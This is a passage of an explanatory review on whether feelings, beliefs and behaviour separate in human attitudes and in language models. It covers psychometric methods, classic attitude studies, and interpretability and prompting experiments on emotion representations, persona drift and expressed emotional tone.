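# Whether Feelings, Beliefs and Behaviour Are Separable in the Attitudes of Language Models

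## What are the components of an attitude, and what would count as separating them?

In psychology, an attitude is an evaluation of some object as good or bad to some degree. The object can be nearly anything, such as a person, a policy or a brand of coffee. The handbook chapter *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) defines an attitude as someone's general evaluation of a target entity. An evaluation's valence is its direction, positive or negative.

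Psychologists commonly divide an attitude into three components, a scheme known as the tripartite model. Affect is the feelings evoked by the object of the attitude. Belief, or the cognitive component, is what the person takes to be true of the object. Behaviour is how the person acts, or tends to act, towards it. In Tormala and Rucker's example, a voter may feel happy at the sight of a candidate, think the candidate highly qualified, and habitually vote for candidates of that type.

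The components are usually consistent, but they can conflict. Suppose a woman finds a house spider in the bath. She believes it is harmless, but she feels afraid and leaves the room. Her behaviour matches her fear rather than her belief. A week later, with guests at the door, her belief and fear are the same, but she carries the spider out in a glass, so her behaviour now matches her belief.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also describe feelings about a topic, make factual claims about it, and choose between actions related to it. If these three always went together, a researcher could measure one and infer the others. For instance, a model's stated dislike of fraud would be good evidence that it would refuse to help commit fraud.

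### The counterparts in a language model

In a model, the counterpart of the woman's fear is either unease expressed in its text or an internal pattern of activity that represents fear and shapes the text that follows. The counterpart of her belief is either the statement that house spiders are harmless or an internal encoding of that statement as true. The counterpart of her behaviour is a choice or an action, such as picking one task over another, refusing a request or deleting a file. Words like "feeling" apply to models here only in a functional sense. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a human under an emotion's influence. The study stresses that such patterns do not imply any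 subjective experience.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of mostly human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting this writing well requires modelling people. In its example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and a plausible next sentence depends on what each of them wants and knows. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust its parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. The Assistant then becomes the model's default persona, where a persona is a character the model can speak as. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the model that plays it. They think it is sensible to attribute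 beliefs and goals to a character in a story, but fraught to attribute them to the program that writes the story.

The distinction matters because an attitude must belong to an agent. In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, a survey of research on language models, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrow a social science definition in which every attitude involves an object, acts of constructing and evaluating it, and an agent who performs those acts. They name the model itself as the agent, but they also repeat a description of language models as a "superposition of perspectives", which is hard to reconcile with a single agent.

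*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a more usable criterion. It defines a persona as the latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Behaviour can vary with the situation, as long as the persona and the situation together predict it. By this definition, the woman who flees the spider when alone and removes it before guests has one persona. A model that calls spiders harmless as the Assistant and dreads them as the narrator of a horror story has displayed two, and the contrast between them is not evidence that either has a divided attitude. A model can also change persona without being asked. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, drifts away from the Assistant as it talks with a simulated user in emotional distress. A researcher who measured beliefs at the start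 of that conversation and feelings at the end could mistake the drift for a gap between belief and feeling.

Some of the evidence comes from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute for every token. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and many properties of the text correspond to directions in that space. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that detects such a property. It computes the product *v · h* of a direction *v* and the activations *h*, and a high value indicates that the property is present. In steering, the researcher intervenes by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes.

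Sofroniew and colleagues both probed and steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 using emotion vectors. They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with twelve stories per emotion on each of a hundred topics. To get the vector for an emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. When they used the vectors as probes, the readings depended on meaning as well as wording. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the readings shifted with the dose, even though little else in the prompt changed. To steer the model, they added the "blissful" vector to the tokens that named certain activities. The model then chose those activities over others more often, and their average Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, rose by 212 points.

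### Four senses of "separable"

The claim that feeling, belief and behaviour are separable can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another.

The components may be *distinct when measured*, meaning that they correlate imperfectly. This criterion is easy to meet because noise alone lowers a correlation. If two questionnaires measure the same thing with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 (reliability is the share of variation in scores that is not error), the highest correlation one should expect between them is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. A correlation of 0.7 between a model's stated feelings and stated beliefs would therefore be little evidence that the two are distinct until someone had checked how consistent each measure is when the wording changes.

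Two components of an attitude may be *independently changeable*, meaning that one can be changed while the other stays the same. Researchers can try to do this with a new prompt, steering or further training. If they fail to separate the components this way, the result is hard to interpret, because a different intervention might have succeeded.

The components may be *separately represented*, with a different internal direction for each. However, a probe used to find these directions may pick up vocabulary instead. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure of Sofroniew and colleagues on new stories, but replaced the model's activations with averaged static word vectors, in which each word has one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. These vectors reproduced the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded, even when the stories never named the emotion.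 For example, a story about a desperate man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest is full of words that tend to occur near "desperate". Directions that came from whole stories did reliably better than the vectors for the emotion words alone, and the objection does not affect the steering results. Still, if a "feeling" direction and a "belief" direction differ, the first explanation to rule out is that their training texts used different words.

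Finally, the components may be *distinct in their effects*, each predicting different conduct. Tormala and Rucker cite an experiment in which people solved puzzles. Drawing attention to their feelings about the puzzles tied those feelings more closely to solving puzzles for pleasure, while drawing attention to their beliefs tied the beliefs more closely to solving them as mental exercise. This sense matters most for forecasting what a model will do, because forecasters need not separate two components that predict all the same acts equally well.

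A hypothetical program that recommends restaurants shows how the tests can give conflicting results. It stores one score from −2 to 2 for each restaurant and uses that score both to print a feeling and to set how many tables to book each month. A courtesy rule changes every negative feeling to a neutral 0.

| Stored score | Feeling printed | Tables booked |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
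| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Printed feelings and bookings correlate at 0.88, so they are distinct when measured. They can also be changed independently, since switching off the courtesy rule lowers the printed feelings about the two worst restaurants to −1 and −2 without changing the bookings. But the program fails on representation because it stores only one evaluation of each restaurant. It also fails on effects because, once the stored score is known, the printed feeling gives no further information about bookings.

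Another program, with the opposite profile, stores two scores for each restaurant, one for feeling and one for belief, and every customer review shifts both by the same amount. The scores occupy different places in memory, but they correlate perfectly. To show that there are two, a programmer would have to overwrite one of them.

Post-training could plausibly install something like the courtesy rule in a language model. Developers reward helpful and thoughtful replies, and a model might learn from this to tone down negative feelings in its text without any change in what governs its choices.

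*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which two models represent emotions similarly but behave differently. The study computed the distances between 21 emotion vectors in each of two small models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, and found that the two sets of distances fall in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.813, where 1 would be identical). On the epistemic part of a compliance test, which roughly measures how readily a model gives way about what is true, Qwen scored 0.80 and Llama 0.20. The paper concludes that the difference in compliance arises above the shared emotion representation. That conclusion is reasonable, but two models can represent the relations between emotions similarly without having similar feelings about a particular thing. For example, two people can agree that fear is closer to panic than to pride even if only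 one of them is afraid of spiders.

### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation is a case in which one component changes, or is present, without the other. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) gives exact definitions for research on perception without awareness, using two measures, A and B, under two conditions. In a simple dissociation, A differs between the conditions and B does not. In a double dissociation, A rises from one condition to the other while B falls.

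The weakness of a simple dissociation is that the measure that stayed the same may have been too coarse to detect a change. Suppose steering makes a model's descriptions of spiders more fearful but doesn't change its yes/no answers about whether they are dangerous. The model's belief may be unchanged, or its confidence in those answers may have dropped from 99% to 70%, which a yes/no answer cannot show.

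A double dissociation avoids this problem because both measures demonstrably change. It also rules out one kind of common cause. Suppose that A and B both depend on a single quantity *q*, and that neither ever falls when *q* rises. If A is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1, then *q* must also be higher in condition 2, so B cannot be lower there. If B is lower, then A and B do not both depend on a single *q* in this way.

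Neuropsychologists use the term for a slightly different pattern, in which one brain lesion impairs one function and spares another, while a second lesion does the reverse. In the standard example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. The same proof covers this version, because patients with damage to Broca's area are better at comprehension and worse at production than patients with damage to Wernicke's area.

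Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, obtained double dissociations in six language models. For each of 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, they estimated which 0.1% of the model's neurons (its internal units) mattered most, then disrupted those neurons by giving them the values they would take on an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. Disrupting a model's language neurons caused grammatical errors but left its reasoning mostly intact, while disrupting its physical-reasoning neurons led it to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The method therefore works on language models, but the domains it separated are abilities, not components of an attitude. Of the tasks the paper illustrates, the closest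 to affect is inferring that a person will be angry when someone else takes their credit, which is a belief about another person's feeling.

Even a double dissociation does not show what the second source is. The restaurant program produces one. When the score changes from −2 with the courtesy rule on to −1 with the rule off, the printed feeling falls from 0 to −1 and bookings rise from 0 to 1. The program does have two parts, a score and a rule about what to print, but only the score is an evaluation. Psychologists have met the same difficulty. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* fits a double dissociation between two kinds of short-term memory with a model that has no dedicated module for either, and *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that distributed networks, which include language models, can produce double dissociations without separable parts in any strong sense. A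 double dissociation in a model's attitudes would therefore rule out the simplest unified account but not several others.

### Why text makes the matter harder

Researchers can measure several physically different things in a person. *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence* (Michalska and Díaz, 2025) describes a typical fear response as a combination of bodily arousal, a fearful face, a judgement that there is a threat and a desire to flee. Many studies find that such signals agree weakly or not at all, so the body is an imperfect check on what a person reports. It is still a separate check, because writing "I am calm" on a form does not stop a person's palms from sweating. Response speed is also informative. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which people who had stated their attitude to some puzzles three times later reported it faster than people who had stated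 it once.

Researchers often measure all three components of a model's attitude in the same way, through its answers to questions. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked whether a model's values, beliefs, attitudes and intentions differ in how firmly they resist disagreement from peers. They measured each with a yes-or-no question. One question is whether the model personally values promoting green energy. Another is whether its feeling toward green energy is positive "because of its financial benefits", which brings in a belief about the cause of the feeling. If answers to such questions shift at different rates, the answers alone cannot show whether the cause is a difference between the components or in the wording of the questions.

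The method a researcher uses to read a model's answer can itself create a gap. Ma and colleagues distinguish studies that take the model's most probable option as its answer from studies that interpret the text it writes, and they cite work in which the two methods give different answers to the same question. Measures of choice can have the same problem. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, they compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", and they call the result a self-reported preference. An agent that can send emails or run code provides better evidence of behaviour, because its output has consequences beyond the conversation. Language models have no close equivalent of reaction time. A standard model does about the same amount of computation for every token, and although the length of its written reasoning varies, training also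 shapes that text.

In language models, activations are the nearest substitute for bodily measures of feeling. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) argues that clinical psychology's methods, including dissociation designs, should transfer to language models' internals, because pretraining already gives models structured representations of characters' emotional states. In support, it reports that probes detect emotion as well in models that have only been pretrained as in post-trained ones. This shows that the information appears during pretraining, but not whose emotion it concerns. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, and do not by themselves provide a lasting record of any one character's state, including the Assistant's. A high reading for "afraid" while a model answers a question about spiders may therefore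 reflect the user's fear rather than the Assistant's.

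## How far do feelings, beliefs and behaviour separate in people?

The tripartite model took its standard form in 1960, when the psychologists Milton Rosenberg and Carl Hovland proposed that an attitude is a predisposition to respond to something with feelings, beliefs and actions. Researchers cannot observe the predisposition directly, so they infer it from the responses. According to Simply Psychology's *Components of Attitude*, Rosenberg and Hovland counted reports of feeling and bodily reactions as evidence of affect, stated beliefs and perceptual judgements as evidence of cognition, and overt actions and statements of intent as evidence of behaviour.

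These specifications made the model testable. If a single predisposition produces all three kinds of response, they should correlate. But if they correlate perfectly, psychologists gain nothing by distinguishing them. Correlations clearly above zero and clearly below one would therefore support the model.

### Testing the three components

The correlation between feelings and beliefs depends partly on how researchers measure them. For example, some people tend to tick the extreme boxes on any questionnaire, and for that reason alone their answers about feelings and beliefs will resemble each other.

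In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect this problem. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and compares the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits do, which is called discriminant validity.

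Suppose a researcher measures fear of snakes with a questionnaire and a heart-rate monitor, and the belief that snakes are dangerous with a questionnaire and a bet on whether a snake will bite. In each measure, the fear or belief accounts for 50% of the variation, the method for 40% and random error for 10%. The true correlation between fear and belief is 0.5. The expected correlations are as follows.

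| Measures compared | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Fear by questionnaire and fear by heart rate | 0.50 |
| Fear by questionnaire and belief by questionnaire | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.65 |
| Fear by heart rate and belief by questionnaire | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

A researcher who used only questionnaires would find a correlation of 0.65 and overestimate how closely fear and belief are related, while comparing heart rates with questionnaires would give 0.25, an underestimate. A researcher with all the measures can see the problem, because the questionnaires about different things agree better than the two measures of fear do. Dividing 0.25 by 0.50 also gives the true correlation, 0.50.

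Ostrom applied this method to attitudes towards the church in 1969, and Kothandapani applied it to women's attitudes towards birth control in 1971. Both used four kinds of attitude scale for each component. Ostrom found that the components correlated so highly that little was unique to any of them. Kothandapani found a clearer separation, and intentions to act best distinguished women who used contraception from those who did not. However, all the scales consisted of verbal statements, so both studies varied the format of the questions but not the kind of evidence.

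In *Attitudinal Affect and Behavioral Intentions*, Kilty used the same logic to compare people's feelings with what they intended to do. In over 80% of the comparisons, the two shared less than 30% of their variance (a correlation below about 0.55). Kilty concluded that feelings and intentions are distinct.

The best-known test is Breckler's *Empirical validation of affect, behavior, and cognition as distinct components of attitude* (1984). Breckler argued that a proper test must meet five conditions, the most important being that it includes nonverbal measures of affect and behaviour and that the object of the attitude is physically present. He therefore used a live snake to study attitudes to snakes. He recorded participants' heart rates and reported moods, asked what they would do around the snake, and observed how closely they would approach it. The three-component model fitted the data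 well, with correlations between components ranging from 0.38 to 0.71.

In a second study, Breckler used only verbal reports and no snake, and the correlations between components were higher, as one would expect if shared methods inflate correlations. But Breckler removed the snake and the nonverbal measures together, so the comparison cannot show how much each mattered. The snake's absence might itself have raised the correlations, because a person who has to imagine a snake may feel little fear and may base their report on their beliefs about snakes. A survey of nature centre visitors, summarised in NAAEE's *Perception of snakes effectively measured through attitude and behavior survey*, found that people respond differently to snakes in the abstract and in person.

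Tomažič (2011), in *Pre-Service Biology Teachers' and Primary School Students' Attitudes*, found that trainee biology teachers knew more about snakes than schoolchildren did, but that the two groups did not differ significantly in their fear of snakes. This is only weak evidence that feelings and beliefs separate, since someone can learn a lot about snake biology without changing their mind about whether snakes are dangerous.

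### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error lowers correlations, but researchers who know how reliable each measure is can estimate what the correlation would have been without the error:

r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose a questionnaire about feelings has a reliability of 0.6, a questionnaire about beliefs has a reliability of 0.7, and their scores correlate at 0.45. Correcting for measurement error gives an estimated true correlation of 0.45 / √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.69. Feelings and beliefs appear to share 20% of their variance (0.45²) before the correction and 48% after it.

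The same reliabilities would turn Kilty's boundary of 0.55 into about 0.85, which would greatly weaken the case for distinct components. Reliabilities this low do occur. *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (Hassad, 2007) surveyed 227 statistics teachers about a new style of teaching and found reliabilities from 0.65 to 0.85 for the five attitude subscales. Correcting the correlation between two subscales with reliabilities near 0.65 would raise it by more than half.

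The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, so it doesn't correct for errors they share because they use the same method. If a habit of ticking extreme boxes inflates the correlation between two questionnaires, the correction inflates it further. The formula can also give impossible results. With the reliabilities above, an observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 1.08, a sign that some assumption has failed.

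The objection about random error applies less to Breckler's correlations, because he estimated them between latent variables. Each latent variable was inferred from several measures, which allows for error in any one of them. The correlations are therefore good evidence that fear of snakes, beliefs about snakes and behaviour towards snakes are not the same thing.

Correlations in Breckler's range are compatible with a common source for feeling, belief and behaviour. In Rosenberg and Hovland's model, as Green describes it in *Affective, evaluative, and behavioral components of attitudes toward statistics*, the three components are related factors beneath a single higher-order factor, the attitude. Suppose that feeling correlates at 0.4 with belief and 0.5 with behaviour, and that belief correlates at 0.7 with behaviour, all within Breckler's range. A single attitude that correlates at 0.53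 with feeling, 0.75 with belief and 0.94 with behaviour would reproduce these values, because the correlation between any two components would be the product of their correlations with the attitude (for example, 0.53 × 0.75 is about 0.40). With only three components, a single attitude usually fits in this way, so the fit is not evidence that the attitude exists.

### One evaluation with several sources

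Many psychologists came to doubt that an attitude has components at all, a change that Schwarz and Lee (2019) trace through textbooks. In 1948, a leading textbook defined an attitude as an enduring organisation of motivational, emotional, perceptual and cognitive processes. Researchers then had trouble finding stable relationships between these processes, and the field came to focus on evaluation. By 1970, the psychologist Daryl Bem defined attitudes simply as "likes and dislikes".

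Zanna and Rempel proposed in 1988 that an attitude is a single summary evaluation based on information from feelings, beliefs and past behaviour. The tripartite model has the same three elements, but Rosenberg and Hovland treated them as effects of an attitude rather than its sources.

The direction of causation matters for interpreting correlations, because effects of a common cause should correlate with each other, but the sources of an attitude need not. A restaurant's overall rating may combine the quality of its food with the friendliness of its staff, even if the two are unrelated across restaurants. A low correlation between feelings and beliefs is therefore a problem for Rosenberg and Hovland's view but not for Zanna and Rempel's.

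Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen also treated an attitude as one evaluation, but they gave beliefs the main role in producing it. In Fishbein's expectancy-value model, an attitude is

A = Σ bᵢ × eᵢ

where bᵢ is how probable the person thinks it is that the object has attribute *i*, and eᵢ is how good or bad they consider that attribute. Take someone's attitude to a snake in the garden. They are 90% sure that it eats pests, which they value at +2. They think there is a 10% chance that it will bite, which they rate at −3, and a 50% chance that it will alarm visitors, which they rate at −1. Their attitude is 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = +1.0, mildly favourable.

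Someone with exactly these beliefs might still hate having the snake there. Consumer psychologists have disputed whether this is possible, as Bodur, Brinberg and Coupey describe in *Beliefs Affect Intention and Behavior*. Fishbein and Susan Middlestadt argued that once researchers have measured the right beliefs, other factors "will explain little, if any, variance" in attitudes. In their view, if feelings seem to add something, the researchers may have asked about the wrong beliefs. Their opponents held that feelings influence attitudes directly.

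There is good evidence that feelings or simple associations can shape attitudes even when beliefs play little part. Tormala and Rucker cite experiments in which people came to like nonsense words just from seeing them repeatedly. In others, pairing a neutral thing with something pleasant or unpleasant made people like or dislike it, even when they did not remember the pairings. It is hard to name beliefs that would explain these results.

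An experiment on a new brand of pen suggests that feelings can change attitudes with or without changing people's thoughts. The researchers put some participants in a happy mood before showing them an advertisement. Participants who expected to make a decision about the pen thought about it carefully, and their good mood made their thoughts about it more positive, which improved their attitudes. Participants with no reason to think carefully also came to like the pen more, but their thoughts about it were no more positive. They seem to have treated their good mood as a sign that they liked the pen.

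Psychologists have also tried to determine statistically how many components attitudes have. Bagozzi and Burnkrant (1979) reanalysed data from Fishbein and Ajzen and argued for separate affective and cognitive factors. A later critique, *Attitude organization and the attitude-behavior relation*, agreed that the attitude data alone could not rule out the two-factor model, but showed that other models consistent with a single component were also plausible. It argued that there was a good case for using the single-component model to predict behaviour.

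### Do feelings and beliefs have different effects?

If statistical models cannot show how many components attitudes have, experiments on the effects of feelings and beliefs may be more informative. These experiments require comparable measures of each. In 1994, Crites, Fabrigar and Petty published scales that can be used for almost any object. People rate how the object makes them feel, with words such as "happy" or "tense", and separately rate its qualities, such as whether it is useful or safe. A third scale measures their overall evaluation. Because the scales have a similar format, a difference between feelings and beliefs is less likely to result from how the questions are asked.

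Fabrigar and Petty (1999) tested whether the basis of an attitude affects which messages change it. As Tormala and Rucker describe the experiment, participants learned about a fictional sea animal called a lemphur. Some received favourable facts about its attributes and its value to the local economy, while others received material designed to evoke positive emotions. All then received a negative message, either an encyclopedia entry or a gruesome account of a lemphur attacking a person. The encyclopedia entry did more to change attitudes based on facts, and the account of the attack did more to change those based on emotion.

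This crossover is hard to explain if people retain only a single number for how much they like lemphurs. They must also retain something about where that number came from. The crossover still fits Zanna and Rempel's view, because a summary evaluation can have different sources and be easier to change through the one it is based on.

Wording can produce similar effects. In one experiment, participants received the same arguments for donating blood, introduced with either "I feel that" or "I think that". People with more emotional attitudes found the "I feel that" version more persuasive, while people with more cognitive attitudes found the "I think that" version more persuasive. In other studies, whether people thought their attitudes were emotional predicted what persuaded them, independently of what those attitudes were actually based on. A difference in results between "feeling" and "belief"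 questions may therefore come from the words "feel" and "think".

Tormala and Rucker cite research in which people's feelings predicted their overall attitudes and behaviour better than their beliefs did when the two conflicted. Similarly, *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors* found that people's intentions correlated more strongly with their attitudes about whether a behaviour is pleasant than with their attitudes about whether it is beneficial. The two kinds of attitude also correlated fairly strongly with each other, so they overlap considerably.

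Research on prejudice offers a more direct comparison, because its vocabulary follows the tripartite model. Noba's *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping* defines prejudice as emotional bias, stereotypes as cognitive bias and discrimination as behavioural bias. In 2008, Talaska, Fiske and Chaiken combined 57 studies of racial attitudes and discrimination, and found that emotional prejudice was about twice as closely related to discrimination as stereotypes and other beliefs were. *How Affectively-Based and Cognitively-Based Attitudes Drive Intergroup Behaviours* cites this result and a meta-analysis of contact between groups that came to a similar conclusion.

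Talaska and colleagues also distinguished discrimination that researchers observed from discrimination that people reported. Emotional prejudice was closely related to both, but stereotypes and beliefs were related only to reported discrimination. One explanation is that people try to make their answers consistent, so someone who expresses a belief in a questionnaire also reports behaviour that matches it. If so, a study that used only questionnaires would have overestimated how closely beliefs are related to discrimination.

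### From attitudes to actions

The most famous evidence of a gap between what people say and what they do comes from the sociologist Richard LaPiere. Between 1930 and 1932, he travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, auto-camps and restaurants. Only one refused to serve them. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, over 90% said they would not.

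The proprietors' attitudes may still have affected their behaviour. LaPiere's letter asked about Chinese guests in general, while the staff had met a particular, well-dressed couple. Campbell also argued in 1963 that refusing someone by letter is easier than refusing them in person, so a mildly prejudiced proprietor might refuse only by letter, while a very prejudiced one would refuse both ways. A proprietor would be inconsistent only if they accepted Chinese guests by letter and turned them away at the door. LaPiere found very different refusal rates in the two situations, but his results provide almost no evidence about whether the more prejudiced proprietors were more likely to discriminate, because only one establishment refused the couple in person.

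Later studies did measure that relationship, and Allan Wicker reviewed 42 of them in 1969. Frymier's textbook reports that the correlations ranged from near zero to 0.60 and that most were quite low. MeasuringU's *Do Attitudes Predict Behavior?* adds that they were rarely above 0.30, and a correlation of 0.30 means that attitudes account for 9% of the variation in behaviour. Bem went further, according to Fazio in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations* (2007), and came to regard attitudes as explanations that people give for what they have already done, rather than as causes of behaviour.

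Later reviews found a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour. Kraus (1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38, but individual results vary widely. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) cites correlations as low as −0.20 and as high as 0.73. Much of the research since then has tried to explain this variation.

Attitudes can seem to predict behaviour poorly partly because researchers often measured an attitude to one thing and behaviour towards another. Tormala and Rucker give the example of someone who loves Yosemite National Park but never goes, because visiting also depends on the drive, the crowds and the cost. That person's attitude to visiting Yosemite is a better guide to whether they will go than their attitude to the park. Attitudes predict behaviour best when the measures of each are equally specific, which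 Ajzen and Fishbein called the principle of compatibility.

A general attitude can also predict a general pattern of behaviour. In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen measured people's attitudes to being religious and asked which of 100 religious behaviours they performed, such as praying before meals and donating to religious institutions. The attitudes predicted individual behaviours poorly but predicted the total number of behaviours well.

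The reason is that each act has causes of its own, which tend to cancel out when many acts are added together. Suppose an attitude correlates at only 0.2 with each of 100 acts, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with each other. Its correlation with the total is

(100 × 0.2) / √(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.61

So researchers studying the same people would conclude that the attitude hardly matters if they observed one act, but that it matters a lot if they observed all 100.

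How well an attitude predicts behaviour also depends on the attitude itself. Glasman and Albarracín combined data from 128 experimental conditions, with 4,598 participants in total. They included only studies in which people formed an attitude to something new, so a long history with the object could not have produced both the attitude and the behaviour. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were easy to recall and stable. Direct experience and repeatedly stating an attitude made it easier to recall. Confidence, information relevant to the behaviour, and hearing only one side of an issue made it more stable.

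Even a strong attitude may not lead to action if other people disapprove of the behaviour or the person cannot carry it out. A homeowner may be enthusiastic about solar panels but unable to afford them. The effect of an attitude on behaviour can also vary along the scale. In a study of US congressional elections, voters rated candidates from 1 to 9, and the researchers later asked how they had voted. Votes differed greatly between ratings of 4 and 6, which are on either side of neutral, but little between 1 and 4 or between 6 and 9. An ordinary correlation would not reveal this pattern because it assumes a straight-line relationship.

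Stated intentions are closer to behaviour than attitudes are, but they still differ from it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Intentions therefore seem to influence behaviour, but a researcher who measured only intentions would have overestimated how much behaviour changed.

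A similar drop appears in research on saving energy. In the meta-analysis *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, attitudes correlated at 0.57 with intentions but only 0.31 with self-reported behaviour. The correlation with actual behaviour was 0.34, but this estimate was very imprecise and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.67), so it does not show that attitudes predict actual behaviour less well than self-reported behaviour.

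### Comparing people with models

These findings give researchers something to compare language models with, but correlations across people are not directly comparable with correlations across objects. Breckler's participants all responded to a snake, and he tested whether the more frightened people also had more negative beliefs about it. A researcher studying one model usually asks it about many objects, to see whether it expresses more positive feelings about the ones it describes more favourably.

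Feelings and beliefs tend to correlate much more strongly across objects rated by the same person than across people rating the same object, because people share many likes and dislikes. Nearly everyone, for example, both feels better about holidays than about toothache and thinks holidays are better. Suppose these shared differences between objects are the same for feelings and beliefs, with a variance of 4. Each person's own deviations from the average have a variance of 1 in both, and the deviations in feeling and belief correlate at 0.4. The correlation is then 0.4 across people rating the same object, but (4 + 0.4) / (4 + 1), or 0.88, across objects rated by the same person. A model with a correlation of 0.88 across objects would therefore be no more unified than these people.

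A fairer comparison would keep the attitude object the same and vary the respondent, for instance by testing many models, or one model in many personas. It would then be reasonable to expect moderate correlations between feelings, beliefs and behaviour after correcting for unreliability, and higher correlations when every measure is verbal. A model's general values should also predict its behaviour across many tasks better than in any single task. If a model's stated attitudes fail to predict one action, that alone does not make it less consistent than a person.

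## Do the feelings a model expresses follow the facts and positions it states?

People usually feel relieved when they learn that an alarming story is false, because their alarm depended on believing it. If the feelings a model expresses depend on facts in the same way, telling the model that an alarming headline is false should make its tone more positive.

AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, tested this with four small models: GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. They used 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. In one false headline, a retired MI5 agent confesses on his deathbed to killing Princess Diana. They asked each model to imagine it was capable of emotions and to pick one word on each of six scales, one of which offered "happy", "neutral"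 and "unhappy". In a separate conversation, they showed the model the same headline, labelled as confirmed true or confirmed false, and asked it to reflect on its emotional response in light of the label. They asked each question six times with the options in different orders, and kept an answer only if at least four of the six agreed.

Labelling the false headlines as false raised the share of positive answers from 15% to 68% and cut the share of negative ones from 57% to 13%. Llama chose "calm" over "neutral" or "angry" 7.5% of the time without the label and 99% with it. Nemotron was the exception. Its answers changed much less and became more negative, with 96% of them "unhappy" after the label. Labelling the true headlines as true made little difference to any model. Positive answers rose from 27% to 30%, and negative answers from 41% to 44%.

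One of the largest shifts was in how often Claude chose "confident" over "neutral" or "confused", which rose from 22% to 99.6%. But this scale only partly measures feeling, because someone who has just learned whether a headline is true has good reason to be less confused about it.

The experiment shows that expressed feelings respond to facts in the prompt, but not that they follow the model's beliefs, because AlDahoul and colleagues never asked the models whether the headlines were true. The headlines date from 2023 or earlier, so the models may have seen the fact-checks in training. If Claude already took the Diana story to be false, and its feelings followed its beliefs, the label should have changed little. Either the models did not recognise the headlines as false, or their expressed feelings depended more on the wording of the prompt than on what they would have said about the facts.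 A researcher could test this by picking headlines that a model confidently calls false and checking whether its tone is still negative when they carry no label.

The weak effect of the "true" label is also hard to interpret, because only true headlines received it. Perhaps the models already treat unlabelled headlines as true, so the label adds nothing. Labelling some of the false headlines as true would test this.

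### The same fact with different personas

In a second experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues told the models to pretend to be one of 12 people, such as a 25-year-old Black man or a 60-year-old White woman, and used 300 headlines of each kind. Answers for Black and White personas differed significantly in 84 comparisons, and in 82 of these the models expressed more negative feelings as the Black personas. The subject of the headline hardly mattered. In the median comparison, the odds of a more positive answer were 0.59 times as high for a Black persona as for a White one on headlines unrelated to race, and 0.61 times as high on headlines about race, immigration or policing.

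The table shows the gap between Black and White personas on two of the scales for false headlines. Each answer scores 0 if negative, 1 if neutral and 2 if positive, so a minus sign means the Black personas expressed more negative feelings.

| Model | Mood, no label | Mood, labelled false | Anger, no label | Anger, labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
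| Llama 4 Scout | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.03 | +0.12 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
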